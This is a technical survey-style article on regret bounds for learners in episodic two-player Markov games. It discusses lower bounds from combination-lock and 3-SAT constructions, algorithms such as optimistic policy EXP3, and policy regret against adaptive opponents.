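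Before each episode, the algorithm also has to find the local weights $q$, which the backward recursion for $W_h(s)$ does by solving one convex optimisation problem per state, each with about $N$ variables. Liu and colleagues bound the total work over all episodes by $S_{\text{tot}}^2KN^{7/2}$ operations, up to logarithms, which is roughly $10^{50}$ for the matching game. For a game with ten steps and 100 states at each step, a million episodes would require more than $10^{5{,}400}$ tables. If that game had ten actions, V-OL would need to store about 11,000 numbers and do a few arithmetic operations per step.

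Appel and Kosoy do not address computation in their bound, and in 2025 they asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm could have regret of order $\sqrt K$ times a polynomial in $H$, $S$ and $A$. Liu and colleagues ask the same question for simultaneous moves. As of early December 2026, no algorithm appeared to have settled it. The best polynomial-time regret guarantees against an arbitrary opponent with hidden actions are still of order $K^{2/3}$.

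## Why matching the best fixed policy in hindsight is hard

In a game with one state and one step, a learner can do nearly as well as the best fixed action in hindsight by keeping a running estimate of each action's total reward. With several steps, keeping such averages for each state is not enough. Suppose the opponent in the matching game alternates between "always 1" and "always 2". On average, either action at $s_1$ leads to $x$ half the time, and either action at $x$ earns the reward half the time, so the averages give an estimate of 1/4 for every policy. But "always 1" earns 1/2 per episode on average, while playing 1 at $s_1$ and 2 at $x$ earns nothing. The estimates are wrong because the opponent's actions at the two states are correlated within an episode. To match the best fixed policy, a learner has to detect such correlations, and the number of policies it may have to tell apart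 grows exponentially with the number of steps.

*Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (2011) showed that no algorithm minimises regret in every stochastic game, even against an oblivious opponent. Later results for episodic games show how many episodes or how much computing time a learner needs.

### A combination lock with hidden actions

Tian and colleagues prove their lower bound for hidden actions with a game that works like a combination lock. Each step after the first has two states, labelled 0 and 1, and the learner has actions 0 and 1. A secret code, the same in every episode, gives one instruction per step, either "copy" (play the label of the current state) or "flip" (play the other label).

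Before each episode, the opponent tosses a coin for each step to decide which label is live. The first step takes the learner to either label with equal probability, so it starts in a live state half the time. From a live state, the learner moves to the next live state if it follows the instruction and to the next dead state if it doesn't. Dead states lead only to dead states. At the last step, the reward is 1 with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$ in the live state and $1/2-\varepsilon$ in the dead state, and otherwise 0.

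A learner who follows the whole code gets an average reward of 1/2, which drops to $1/2-\varepsilon$ if it departs from the code even once. Because the live labels are fresh coin tosses, the labels the learner sees are coin tosses whatever it does. Only the final reward carries information about the code, and it is a noisy signal of whether the learner followed all of it. The learner therefore faces a bandit problem with one arm for each of the $2^{H-2}$ possible codes, where one arm has a slightly higher mean reward than the rest.

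For a bandit with $N$ arms, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\min\{\sqrt{NK},K\}$. With $\varepsilon$ set to $\sqrt{2^H/K}$ or 1/4, whichever is smaller, the lock gives

$$\mathrm{ER}_K=\Omega\big(\min\{\sqrt{2^HK},\,K\}\big).$$

For $H=20$, $2^H$ is about a million. Leaving out constants, the learner's average loss does not start to fall until after about a million episodes, and it takes 100 million episodes to fall by a factor of ten. The bound holds even if the learner uses the whole history of the episode. The policy the learner fails to match is Markov, because following the code requires only the current step and label.

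The lock is consistent with the bounds on weaker kinds of regret. An opponent can make every state dead, so the minimax value is only $1/2-\varepsilon$, which a learner achieves by playing at random. The empirical value is the same once each final label has been dead in some episode, because the restricted opponent can then pick a dead distribution at the last step.

In the game version of the lock, the opponent has four actions. In dead states it uses two that fix the next label regardless of what the learner does, and in live states it uses the other two, which make the next label depend on the learner's action. The proof requires the opponent's actions to stay hidden from the learner. A learner who could see them would know at every step whether it was in a live state, so it would discover a wrong instruction as soon as it tried one. With $H=20$ there are 18 instructions, of which it would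 guess about nine wrong. Since half the episodes start in a dead state, it would need about 20 episodes to learn the whole code.

### Visible actions do not remove the obstacle

Liu, Wang and Jin show that the problem remains exponentially hard when the learner sees the opponent's actions. They start from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-player problem in which the player sees only observations that depend on a hidden state. They then build a Markov game from it in which the opponent produces the observations.

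Each step of the POMDP becomes two steps of the game. In the first, the learner is at a state that represents the current observation $o$ and chooses an action $a$, which moves the game to state $(o,a)$. In the second, the opponent chooses the next observation, and the game moves to the corresponding state. The opponent remembers the whole episode, so it can draw each observation with the probability that the POMDP would give it. The learner sees the opponent's action, but that action is the same as the next state, so the learner gets no extra information. A POMDP with $O$ observations and $A$ actions becomes a game with $OA+O$ states.

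The lower bound uses a POMDP with a secret sequence of actions, chosen from four possible actions at each step. The hidden state stays good as long as the player follows the sequence, and turns bad for the rest of the episode after one wrong action. Every observation is the same until the last step, where the reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. A 20-step game simulates a ten-step POMDP with nine secret actions, so there are $4^9=262{,}144$ possible sequences. A learner who tries a new one in every episode needs about 131,000 episodes on average to find the right one, and until then earns 1 less per episode than the best fixed policy. In general, external regret is $\Omega(\min\{K,2^H\})$ in a game with a constant number of states and actions, against an opponent that never changes policy.

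That opponent remembers what the learner did earlier in the episode, so its policy is not Markov. A fixed Markov opponent is easy because the learner faces a single MDP. Liu, Wang and Jin therefore also consider an opponent that picks one of $H$ Markov policies at random before each episode. This opponent can simulate a latent MDP, in which one of several MDPs is drawn at random at the start of each episode and hidden from the learner. Their proof uses a hard latent MDP that Kwon and colleagues constructed. The following game, with ten rounds of two steps each, hides a code in a similar way.

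In each round the learner picks one of four actions. The opponent sees this action, because it is part of the next state, and either continues the episode or ends it without reward. There is a secret code of ten actions. Before each episode, the opponent picks one of eleven policies at random.

- The paying policy continues as long as the learner follows the code, and it pays 1 after the last round.
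- For each round $j$ there is a decoy policy, which never pays. Before round $j$ it always continues. In round $j$ it ends the episode if the learner follows the code and continues otherwise. After round $j$ it continues only while the learner follows the code.

If an episode is still running at the start of round $j$, the opponent is equally likely to be using each of the remaining policies: the decoy for round $j$, the decoys for later rounds, and exactly one other policy. If the learner follows the code in round $j$, the decoy for that round ends the episode and the other policy continues it. If the learner does not follow the code, the other policy ends the episode, while the decoy for round $j$ continues it and replaces the other policy in the next round. In both cases exactly one of the remaining policies ends the episode, so the chance of continuing is the same for all four actions,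 and the learner finds out nothing about the code from whether the episode continues.

After ten rounds only one policy is left, and it is the rewarding policy only if the learner followed the entire code. Playing the code therefore earns an average reward of 1/11 per episode, and every other sequence of actions earns nothing. There are about a million possible codes, and even the right one produces a reward in only about one of every eleven episodes. All eleven policies are Markov, and the learner sees all the opponent's actions.

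Liu, Wang and Jin prove a lower bound of $\Omega(\min\{K,2^H\}/H)$ on external regret for games with on the order of $H$ states and actions and an opponent with $H$ Markov policies. Sublinear regret is still possible when $K$ is exponentially large in $H$. Like the lock example, the bound applies even to learners with unlimited computing power.

This result contradicts the November 2026 remark by Liu and colleagues that sublinear external regret is well established for visible actions. The works they cite bound regret against the minimax value, and in the related work section of the same paper they accurately credit those works only with sublinear regret. In their February paper, they present the work of Liu, Wang and Jin as a response to the impossibility result for hidden actions, although the lower bounds in that work apply to visible actions.

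### When the difficulty is computing time

In other games, a learner could find the best fixed policy from a modest number of episodes if it had enough computing time. Bai and colleagues' example builds on a 2013 construction for MDPs that change between episodes, and uses the problem of learning parity with noise. Each example in that problem consists of $n$ random bits and a label. The label is 0 if the bits in a secret subset of positions have an even sum and 1 if the sum is odd, except that it is flipped with some probability below 1/2. The task is to learn to predict the labels from many examples.

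In the game, the opponent plays the $n$ bits one at a time and then the label. At each step the learner chooses whether to include the current bit in its own sum, and the state records whether that sum is even or odd so far. The learner earns 1 at the end if the state agrees with the label. A policy that includes a fixed set of positions is Markov. If labels are reversed 10% of the time, including the secret subset earns 0.9 on average and including any other subset earns 1/2. The opponent chooses the bits and the label before each episode, so its policy in that episode is also Markov and does not depend on the learner.

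A learner who sees the opponent's actions gets one complete example per episode. With 20 bits, 150 episodes are enough to find the secret subset with about 99% probability by comparing every subset with the labels. This works because the secret subset will agree with about 90% of the labels, and it is very unlikely that any of the million other subsets will agree with even 75%. But the number of subsets to check doubles with each additional bit, and researchers conjecture that no algorithm solves the problem in time polynomial in the number of bits $n$.

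Any polynomial-time algorithm with sublinear external regret would solve this learning problem. One could run it in this game, using examples from the problem as episodes, until its average regret was small, and then use the policy from a randomly chosen episode to predict new labels. The proof works even if the learner sees all $n$ bits at the start of the episode, because it must still predict the label from them. Bai and colleagues note that Radanovic and colleagues proved in 2019 that achieving sublinear external regret is computationally hard.

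Liu, Wang and Jin replace the conjecture about parity with a more standard assumption. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause consists of three variables or their negations and is true if at least one of the three is true.

In the game, the learner assigns a value to one variable at each step. The opponent picks one of the $m$ clauses at random before the episode and plays that clause's number at every step. The learner earns 1 if its assignment satisfies that clause. A deterministic Markov policy for the learner is an assignment, so if some assignment satisfies all clauses, the best fixed policy earns 1 in every episode. Otherwise every assignment fails at least one clause and earns at most $1-1/m$ on average. We could therefore tell from the total reward of an algorithm with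 sublinear regret whether the clauses are satisfiable. If such an algorithm ran in polynomial time, every problem in NP would have an efficient randomised algorithm, which computer scientists consider very unlikely.

The learner knows the transitions and the opponent's $m$ possible policies, and after each episode the opponent reveals which one it used. The only thing the learner doesn't know is which clause comes next, so the difficulty is entirely computational.

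However, the proof as printed covers only learners who commit to a Markov policy before each episode. Suppose there are three variables and the clauses are all eight that contain each variable or its negation. Every assignment fails exactly one clause, so Markov policies earn 7/8. A learner who reads the clause's number from the opponent's first action can instead set the second variable to satisfy that clause, earning 1 in every episode. A high total reward for such a learner would therefore not show that the clauses are satisfiable.

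### If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode

If the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, the learner can estimate how well any of its own policies would have done in that episode, even one that would have led to other states.

Liu, Wang and Jin's algorithm for this setting, optimistic policy EXP3, treats every deterministic Markov policy as one arm of a bandit and starts with equal weights on all of them.

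1. It draws a policy $\mu^k$ according to the weights and plays it for the whole episode.
2. The opponent reveals $\nu^k$. For every policy $\mu$, the learner computes an optimistic estimate $\bar V^k(\mu,\nu^k)$ of the reward that $\mu$ would have earned against $\nu^k$. It works backwards through the steps as in value iteration, with observed transition frequencies and a bonus of order $H\sqrt{S/n}$ for a cell with $n$ visits. Instead of solving a matrix game at each state, it averages over the two given policies.
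3. It gives each policy a new weight proportional to $\exp\{\eta_k\sum_{t\le k}\bar V^t(\mu,\nu^t)\}$, where $\eta_k$ is a learning rate of order $1/(H\sqrt k)$ up to a logarithm.
4. It adds the transitions from this episode to its counts.

Suppose the opponent in the matching game plays "always 1" in 60% of episodes and "always 2" in the rest, and the learner already knows the transitions. The learner has eight deterministic policies, so $\eta_k=\sqrt{\ln 8/(4k)}$. After 100 episodes, the learner's "always 1" policy would have earned 20 more than its "always 2" policy, so the weight on "always 2" is $e^{-1.44}\approx0.24$ times the weight on "always 1". After 10,000 episodes, the difference in earnings is 2,000 and the ratio of the weights is below one in a million.

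The regret has two parts. The first is how far the learner's weighted average falls short of the best single policy when both are scored by the optimistic estimates. The learner sees a score for every policy in every episode, so this part is at most of order $H\sqrt{K\log|\Phi|}$, where $|\Phi|$ is the number of policies. For $|\Phi|=A^{SH}$ this is $\sqrt{H^3SK\log A}$. The second part is the difference between the optimistic estimates and the learner's true rewards. As in value iteration, it is at most the sum of the bonuses along the learner's path.

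The total regret is $\tilde O(\sqrt{H^4S^2AK})$ if $A$ counts pairs of actions, as Liu, Wang and Jin do, or $\tilde O(H^2S\sqrt{ABK})$ if $A$ and $B$ count each player's own actions. This matches the bound for optimistic value iteration but holds against a stronger benchmark. The bound applies to opponents that change policy in every episode and opponents whose policies depend on history.

The learner must score every policy, and there are $10^{1{,}000}$ of them when $H=10$, $S=100$ and $A=10$. The 3-SAT result also applies to this setting, so a polynomial-time method with the same kind of guarantee is unlikely to exist, at least for learners who commit to Markov policies.

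External regret against all history-dependent policies is harder to control because there are far more of them. Liu, Wang and Jin control it when the opponent uses only a limited number $M$ of policies. The best history-dependent policy in hindsight is then a best response to some mixture of those $M$ policies, so the learner needs one arm for each mixture on a fine grid. The logarithm of the number of arms grows only in proportion to $M$. The algorithm restarts whenever the opponent plays a new policy or the count of some cell doubles. Its regret is sublinear if $M$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$.

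If the opponent can use exponentially many policies, revealing them does not help the learner. One example is a game with one state and two actions per player, where the learner earns 1 if the players' actions match at the last step and nothing otherwise. Before each episode, the opponent chooses each of its $H$ actions by a fair coin toss. Every learner earns 1/2 per episode on average, but in hindsight a history-dependent policy can identify the episode from the opponent's first $H-1$ actions and then match its last action.

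With $H=20$ and 10,000 episodes, about 98% of episodes have a sequence of 19 actions that no other episode shares. The best history-dependent policy therefore earns about 0.99 per episode, and the learner's expected regret is more than 4,900. In general, the regret is $\Omega(\min\{K,2^H\})$. The coin tosses were random, so the learner had no pattern to find, and the benchmark policy does better only because it is chosen to fit their outcomes. Against the best Markov policy, which must use the same last action in every episode, the learner's regret is about 40.

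When the opponent reacts to the learner, the best fixed policy in hindsight might not have earned its benchmark reward if the learner had actually played it. Suppose that at each state the opponent plays the action that the learner's policy in the previous episode was less likely to use. In the matching game, a learner who alternates between "always 1" and "always 2" then matches in every episode from the second on. The opponent also alternates, so "always 1" would have earned 1/2 per episode against the same sequence. But a learner who had played "always 1" in every episode would have faced "always 2" and earned nothing.

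Policy regret takes this into account. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers opponents that respond by a fixed rule to the learner's last $m$ policies. It compares the learner with

$$\max_{\mu}\sum_{k=1}^K V_1^{\mu,R(\mu)}(s_1),$$

where $R(\mu)$ is the policy that the opponent would use if the learner always played $\mu$. In the example, the best choice of $\mu$ tosses a fair coin at each state and earns 1/4 per episode, half the external benchmark.

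### If the opponent affects only the rewards

The lower bounds above all need an opponent that can influence where play goes next. Suppose instead that the next state depends only on the current state and the learner's own action, while the opponent's action still affects the reward. Let $d_h^\mu(s,a)$ be the probability that a learner with policy $\mu$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ and plays $a$, and let $r_h^k(s,a)$ be the reward averaged over the opponent's actions in episode $k$. If every episode starts in the same state, then

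$$\sum_{k=1}^K V_1^{\mu,\nu^k}(s_1)=\sum_{h,s,a}d_h^\mu(s,a)\sum_{k=1}^K r_h^k(s,a).$$

The opponent cannot change $d_h^\mu$, so summing over episodes affects only the rewards. The best policy in hindsight is therefore the optimal policy for a single MDP with the average rewards, which dynamic programming finds without searching over all policies. Correlations between the opponent's actions at different steps no longer matter. In a version of the matching game where the learner alone decides whether play goes to $x$, the policy computed from average rewards is optimal against the alternating opponent. It goes to $x$, where either action earns 1/2 on average.

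Several algorithms for MDPs with adversarial rewards cover this case and achieve sublinear regret against the best Markov policy in hindsight. Tian and colleagues single out a 2019 algorithm by Jin and colleagues, whose regret is of order $\sqrt K$ with polynomial factors in $H$, $S$ and $A$. Its learner does not know the transitions and sees only the rewards it receives, so it does not need to see the opponent's actions. Tian and colleagues ask whether V-learning, which has much simpler updates, also has sublinear external regret in this case.

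*Provably Efficient Fictitious Play Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Qiu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) studies two types of games with restricted transitions. In a single-controller game, only one player's actions affect the next state. In a game with factored transitions, each player has its own part of the state, which only that player's actions affect, and chooses its actions based on that part alone. The reward can depend on both players' actions and on the whole state.

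When the learner controls all the transitions, or those of its own part of the state, only the rewards change. In a factored game, these rewards also depend on where the opponent is likely to be, which the learner cannot influence. A learner with no control over transitions can choose its action in each state separately, because its actions do not affect later states. The remaining difficulty is that the opponent determines how often each state comes up.

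In both types of games, Qiu and colleagues obtain external regret of order $\sqrt K$ for each player. Their algorithms estimate the game from counts, add bonuses, and gradually shift each player's policy towards actions with higher estimated values. The algorithms avoid the optimisation problem that Jin and colleagues' method solves at every update, but they require more information, since each player must see the opponent's policy from the previous episode.

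A player's regret guarantee holds even if the opponent does not run the algorithm. Qiu and colleagues define a player's regret for any sequence of opponent policies, including an adversarial one. The bound on the sum of both players' regrets does require both to run the algorithms, and it shows that their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

If the opponent changes the transitions only a little, intermediate guarantees are possible. In their February paper, Liu and colleagues describe a 2023 algorithm by Jin and colleagues that allows arbitrary rewards and adapts to how much the transitions change. In Markov games, its worst-case bound is linear in $K$, like those of the methods for dynamic regret.

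An opponent with full control over transitions is also manageable if every state can be reached by only one path, as in a game tree that records all earlier moves. The probability of reaching a state is then a product of one factor for the learner's choices, one for the opponent's and one for chance. If the learner's policy is fixed, its factor is the same in every episode, so the sum over episodes again affects only the opponent's and chance factors. Liu, Wang and Jin cite several no-regret algorithms for such games. These algorithms do not contradict the exponential lower bounds, because turning a general Markov game into a tree requires a separate state for every history, and the number of histories usually grows exponentially with $H$.

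## What must stay fixed for the proofs to hold

The upper bounds so far let the opponent change policy in every episode, but their proofs assume that other things stay fixed: the rules of the game, what the players know when they choose and, for some kinds of regret, how the opponent reacts to the learner. A proof may fail without one of these assumptions, or it may need it only to define the benchmark.

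### The rules of the game

The bonus in optimistic minimax value iteration relies on every visit to a cell $(h,s,a,b)$ drawing the next state from the same distribution. If that distribution changes between episodes, the learner's averages mix data from the old and new distributions, while the bonus keeps shrinking as if all the data were still relevant.

In a game with one state and no opponent, suppose action 1 gives a reward of 1 for its first $n$ plays and 0 afterwards, while action 2 always gives 0.5. After the drop, a learner that plays the action with the higher average reward needs $n$ more plays of action 1 before that action's average falls to 0.5, and it loses 0.5 on each of them compared with action 2. For $n=5{,}000$ the loss is 2,500. Over all 10,000 plays, the learner still earns as much as it would by always playing action 2, because it gained 2,500 relative to action 2 in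 the first 5,000 plays.

An adversary who knows the algorithm can do more damage. Single-agent value iteration plays the action with the highest entry in its Q-table, so the adversary can predict that action. If there are two actions, and in every episode the predicted one gives reward 0 and the other gives reward 1, the learner's total reward after $K$ episodes is 0. Playing the better of the two actions in every episode would have given at least $K/2$.

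Algorithms that work without seeing the opponent's actions handle rule changes better, because a rule change is equivalent to an extra move by the opponent. Suppose the opponent chooses both $b$ and a version number for the game. This larger game has fixed rules, and a learner who cannot see the opponent's actions observes the same things in it as in the changing game. The bounds for V-OL and the November 2026 algorithm do not depend on the number of opponent actions, so they still apply as long as the rule changes do not depend on the action the learner is about to draw.

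The benchmark becomes the minimax value of the larger game. In the last example this value is 1/2, so the learner earns about $K/2$ instead of nothing. If one version of the game never gives any reward, the value is 0 and the guarantee is vacuous. The drift lemma in Liu and colleagues' proof already covers every possible transition kernel. The proof relies on the rules being fixed only when it compares the learner with a minimax policy that must secure the same values in every episode.

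One could instead ask the learner to match the minimax value of the current version in each episode. No learner can do this if the changes are unpredictable, just as no learner has low dynamic regret against an opponent who picks its policy by a coin toss. Any such guarantee must therefore depend on how much the game changes. In the example with one change in 10,000 plays, Wei and Luo's dynamic-regret bound of order $\sqrt{LT}$, with $L=2$, is about 141 before constants, compared with the 2,500 the learner lost by relying on averages.

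Changes in rewards are easier to handle than changes in transitions, and the 2023 algorithm by Jin and colleagues has to adapt only to the latter. To compete with the best fixed policy, the learner needs some limit on how much the transitions change. Tian and colleagues first proved their combination-lock bound for a single learner in an MDP that changes every episode, and then used it to construct a game. So the regret can be of order $\min\{\sqrt{2^HK},K\}$ even without an opponent.

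A game with one state has no transitions to change. *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (2022) studies two learning players whose payoff matrix can change every round. Each player's external regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt T$, however the matrices change. The paper also bounds the total duality gap and the distance between the players' total payoffs and the sum of the rounds' minimax values. Both grow more slowly than $T$ if the total change in the matrices also does.

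*On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (2023) uses the related fact that the two players' dynamic regrets add up to at least zero when each is measured against that player's own equilibrium strategy in the current game. This holds because one player's equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game, and the other's holds the payoff to at most that value. A player can therefore beat its benchmark only if the other player falls short of its own by at least as much.

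### Memory within an episode

In the protocol for hidden actions, both players commit to Markov policies before the episode starts. Proofs for visible actions do not need this commitment, because the learner's maximin distribution guarantees at least the maximin value against any distribution over columns.

Tian and colleagues' analysis of Nash Q-learning, which contains an error elsewhere, shows this in another way. It starts from

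$$\bar V_h^k(s_h^k)\le\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu_h^k}\big[\bar Q_h^k(s_h^k,a,b_h^k)\big],$$

where $b_h^k$ is the action that the opponent actually took. How the opponent arrived at that action is irrelevant. The analysis then replaces the average over $a$ by the entry for the action the learner drew, and treats the difference as noise with mean zero. This step requires the players to move simultaneously. At state $x$ of the matching game, a fair coin earns 1/2 on average against either action, but an opponent who sees the result of the toss mismatches it every time. The difference is then 1/2 on every visit, so it is not noise.

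If the benchmark is the minimax value, the hidden-action proofs also appear to hold under a weaker assumption than the protocol's, because the opponent can react to earlier moves in the episode. V-OL's bandit algorithms have guarantees for any sequence of losses, including losses that depend on what happened earlier in the episode. In the November algorithm, an opponent with memory could make the transition kernel depend on earlier moves. But the quantity in the drift lemma is a sum over steps, and each term depends only on the current state, the learner's action and the next state. Memory does not help an opponent maximise such a sum, for the same reason that an MDP always has an optimal Markov policy. Liu and colleagues state their theorem only for opponents who commit to Markov policies.

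They do need the commitment for the empirical benchmark, which collects one distribution per state from each episode. The earlier opponent, who tosses a coin at $s_1$ and repeats the result at $x$, always plays at $x$ the action by which the learner arrived, so it has two distributions there instead of one. The empirical value of $x$ is 1/2 whether both distributions go into the collection or they are first averaged into one fair coin. Yet a learner who repeats its own action from $s_1$ earns 1 at $x$ every time, so neither version of the benchmark measures how predictable this opponent is.

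### What the opponent knows when it chooses

The bounds for value iteration, V-OL and the November algorithm hold even if the opponent sees $\mu^k$ before it chooses $\nu^k$. These algorithms draw a new action at each state, so the opponent still does not know which action the learner will take.

Optimistic policy EXP3 draws one deterministic policy and plays it for the whole episode. In the matching game, if all eight policies have equal weight, the learner earns 1/4 per episode on average against an opponent who knows only the weights. An opponent who sees the drawn policy can mismatch at $s_1$ every time, so the learner earns nothing and falls short of the minimax value by $K/4$ over $K$ episodes. The guarantee therefore requires the opponent to choose its policy without seeing the draw.

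If the benchmark is the minimax value, it makes little difference whether the opponent is oblivious or adaptive, because neither the benchmark nor the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality requires the opponent to fix its policies in advance. Liu and colleagues give regret bounds for one bandit algorithm that V-learning can use. Over $n$ rounds, the bounds are of order $\sqrt{An\log(1/\delta)}$ against an oblivious opponent and $\sqrt{An\log(A/\delta)}$ against an adaptive one. With $A=10$ and $\delta=0.01$, the second is only about 22% larger. The difference matters more for the empirical benchmark, where it adds the extra factor of $S^{1/4}$ to the bound for epoch V-learning.

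An adversary may also pick the starting state of each episode. This does not give it an easy way to raise Nash-value regret, because a bad starting state lowers the benchmark $V_1^*(s_1^k)$ as well as the learner's reward. In proofs based on optimism, the estimates are at least the Nash value at every state, so the comparison can begin from any state. The November algorithm uses the same global weights in every starting state and can compute its local weights before the starting state is revealed. All candidate tables predict 0 at the first step, so a change of starting state does not create drift there.

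Starting every episode from the same state, or from a fixed distribution over states, matters when the goal is to output one good policy, as in self-play. The results on policy regret in Markov games also assume one or the other.

### Regret that counts the opponent's reactions

Policy regret, unlike external regret, lets the opponent react to the comparison policy. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora describe an opponent by response functions $f_1,f_2,\dots$, so that its policy in episode $k$ is $\nu^k=f_k(\mu^1,\dots,\mu^k)$. The learner's policy regret is

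$$\mathrm{PR}_K=\max_{\mu}\sum_{k=1}^K V_1^{\mu,\,f_k(\mu,\dots,\mu)}(s_1)-\sum_{k=1}^K V_1^{\mu^k,\nu^k}(s_1).$$

The benchmark policy faces the opponent that it would have produced by playing $\mu$ from the start.

External regret and policy regret can differ greatly. Suppose the opponent alone sets the reward, giving 1 if the learner repeats its policy from the previous episode and 0 otherwise. A learner that chooses between two policies by coin toss before each episode earns about $K/2$. Its external regret is zero, since no policy would have earned more from the same sequence of rewards. Its policy regret is about $K/2$, because sticking to either policy would have earned almost $K$.

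Nash-value regret is the special case in which the opponent plays a best response to the learner's current policy in every episode, so the benchmark per episode is the minimax value $\max_\mu\min_\nu V_1^{\mu,\nu}$. For this case Nguyen-Tang and Arora cite Tian and colleagues' bound for Nash Q-learning. That bound is false, but the $\sqrt K$ bound for optimistic value iteration can replace it.

The results for other reactions cover progressively more restricted opponents. An opponent with memory $m$ reacts only to the learner's last $m$ policies, including the current one, and an opponent with $m=0$ is oblivious.

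| Opponent | Policy regret over $K$ episodes |
|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | At least of order $K$ |
| Memory $m\ge0$, $M$ policies, rule may change | At least of order $\sqrt{K(SA/M)^M}$ |
| Memory $m\ge1$, fixed rule | At least of order $\min\{K,A^{HS}\}$ |
| Memory 1, fixed and consistent rule | $\tilde O(H^3S^2AB+\sqrt{H^5SA^2BK})$ |
| Memory $m$, fixed and consistent rule | $\tilde O\big((m-1)H^2SAB+\sqrt{H^3SAB}\,(SAB(H+\sqrt S)+H^2)\sqrt{K/d^*}\big)$ |

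The lower bounds are for the worst case, and both upper bounds assume that the learner sees the opponent's actions.

An opponent with unlimited memory can punish the learner forever for its first move. Suppose there are two actions, and a hidden coin toss decides which is the right first move. The opponent gives reward 1 in every episode if the learner's first move was right, and 0 in every episode if it was wrong. The learner's first move is wrong half the time and it can never repair the mistake, so its expected policy regret is at least $K/2$.

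Bounding the opponent's memory is not enough if its response rule can change over time. An oblivious opponent does not react to the learner, so policy regret equals external regret, and lower bounds for external regret carry over. For example, the bound in the table's second row applies to a game with $SA+S$ states. With $S=M=10$ and $A=4$, there are 50 states and $(SA/M)^M$ is about a million, so the learner needs on the order of a million episodes before its average regret starts to fall.

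In a game with one state and one step, bounded memory is enough for sublinear policy regret. The learner can repeat each action for a block of $\tau$ rounds, so that the opponent's memory of the previous block's action affects only the start of the block. These starts add about $mK/\tau$ to the regret. Using a bandit algorithm to choose the action for each of the $K/\tau$ blocks adds about $\tau\sqrt{K/\tau}=\sqrt{\tau K}$. For small $m$, the best $\tau$ is about $K^{1/3}$, which makes both terms of order $K^{2/3}$. With a million rounds and blocks of 100, the terms are about 10,000$m$ and 10,000. Dekel and colleagues showed in 2014 that no algorithm can improve on the $K^{2/3}$ rate in this bandit setting, where the losses may change over time.

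An opponent's rule for reacting to the learner's policy can be arbitrarily hard to learn even if the rule never changes. In a game with ten steps, one state per step and two actions, the learner has 1,024 deterministic policies. The opponent can give a reward only when the learner's policy matches a secret one, so the learner has to try about 512 policies on average. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Seeing $\nu^k$ after the episode does not help, because the opponent's response to one policy does not reveal its response to another.

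### Opponents with predictable reactions

Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore add a consistency condition. If two sequences of learner policies prescribe the same behaviour at state $s$ and step $h$, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. Against a deterministic learner, the opponent then has at most $HSA$ action distributions, one for each step, state and learner's action. The learner can estimate each one from the opponent's past actions.

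For memory 1, the algorithm computes an optimistic value for every deterministic policy and plays the policy with the highest value. To compute each value, it adds a bonus for uncertain transitions and uses the most favourable of the opponent's responses that still fit the data.

This approach doesn't extend directly to longer memory, because the algorithm may switch policies often, and after each switch the opponent may still react to older policies for up to $m-1$ episodes. For $m>1$, the learner works in about $\log\log K$ long epochs. In each epoch it plays $HSAB$ exploratory policies, one for each cell. It plays each one for $m-1$ episodes without recording anything, then for many more while collecting data. It then discards the policies that appear to perform too poorly. With $H=S=A=B=2$ and a million episodes, there are 16 exploratory policies in each of about four epochs, so the learner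 switches only about 64 times. The learner has to know an upper bound on $m$.

The number $d^*$ in the last bound is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches a state and plays a given action there. If some policy reaches a state only once in 10,000 episodes, the main term is 100 times as large as for $d^*=1$. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some dependence on $d^*$ is unavoidable but have not proved it. The conditions on the rule need not hold exactly. If the logarithms of the opponent's action probabilities differ by up to $\zeta$ where the rule requires them to be equal, the bound grows by a term of order $\zeta K$.

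In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora studies a learner that sees neither the state nor the opponent's actions, only its own observations. The opponent has memory $m$ and a fixed rule, which must satisfy a Lipschitz condition. The condition uses the prediction the opponent would make, at each point in the episode, of the learner's next action distribution, given what the opponent has seen and a fixed reference policy for the opponent's own play. If the learner changes its policies, the opponent's response may change by at most $L$ times as much as this prediction does. A second condition, weak revealing, requires that differences between possible games show up in the learner's next few observations.

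The algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data and plays one optimistic policy per epoch. An epoch ends when it reaches its maximum length, which doubles each time, or when the data refute the model behind the policy. Policy regret is

$$\tilde O\big(H\sqrt{H\beta d_EK}+mH\log K\big),$$

where $d_E$ measures the complexity of the possible models and $\beta$ the size of the confidence set. The memory $m$ appears only in the second term, because the learner has to wait for the opponent's response to settle only when it starts a new epoch. The $\sqrt{d_EK}$ dependence is necessary even if the learner's observations reveal the state and the opponent never reacts. Arora also extends the result to opponents whose memory is unlimited but fades geometrically.

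These conditions exclude some natural opponents, including exact best responders. Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested opponent has reason to react consistently, but a best response also depends on what the learner will do later. Suppose only the opponent acts at the first step. It can stop, which gives the learner 0.3, or continue to a state where the learner's action 1 pays 0.4 and action 2 pays 0. The best response is to stop if the learner plans to play 1 and to continue if it plans to play 2. The learner's first-step behaviour is the same under both plans, so this opponent violates consistency. It also violates Arora's condition for every $L$, because the predicted behaviour at the first step is the same.

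Best responses can also jump when the learner's policy barely changes. At state $x$, the best response to a learner who plays 1 with probability 0.51 is to play 2, and the best response to 0.49 is to play 1. The learner's distributions differ by 0.04 in total and the responses by 2, so $L$ would have to be at least 50. Closer probabilities would require a larger $L$. The policy-regret theorems therefore do not cover the most hostile opponent in a zero-sum game, though the Nash-value bounds do.

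The opponent may instead respond to the learner's individual moves. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) studies matrix games that players repeat without resetting, where each player may base its next action on the history of play. Even if every player remembers only a few rounds, one early move can affect play much later, because each player reacts to the other's reactions. The paper's measure, repeated policy regret, compares the learner with the best alternative strategies in hindsight, with everyone responding to the changed history.

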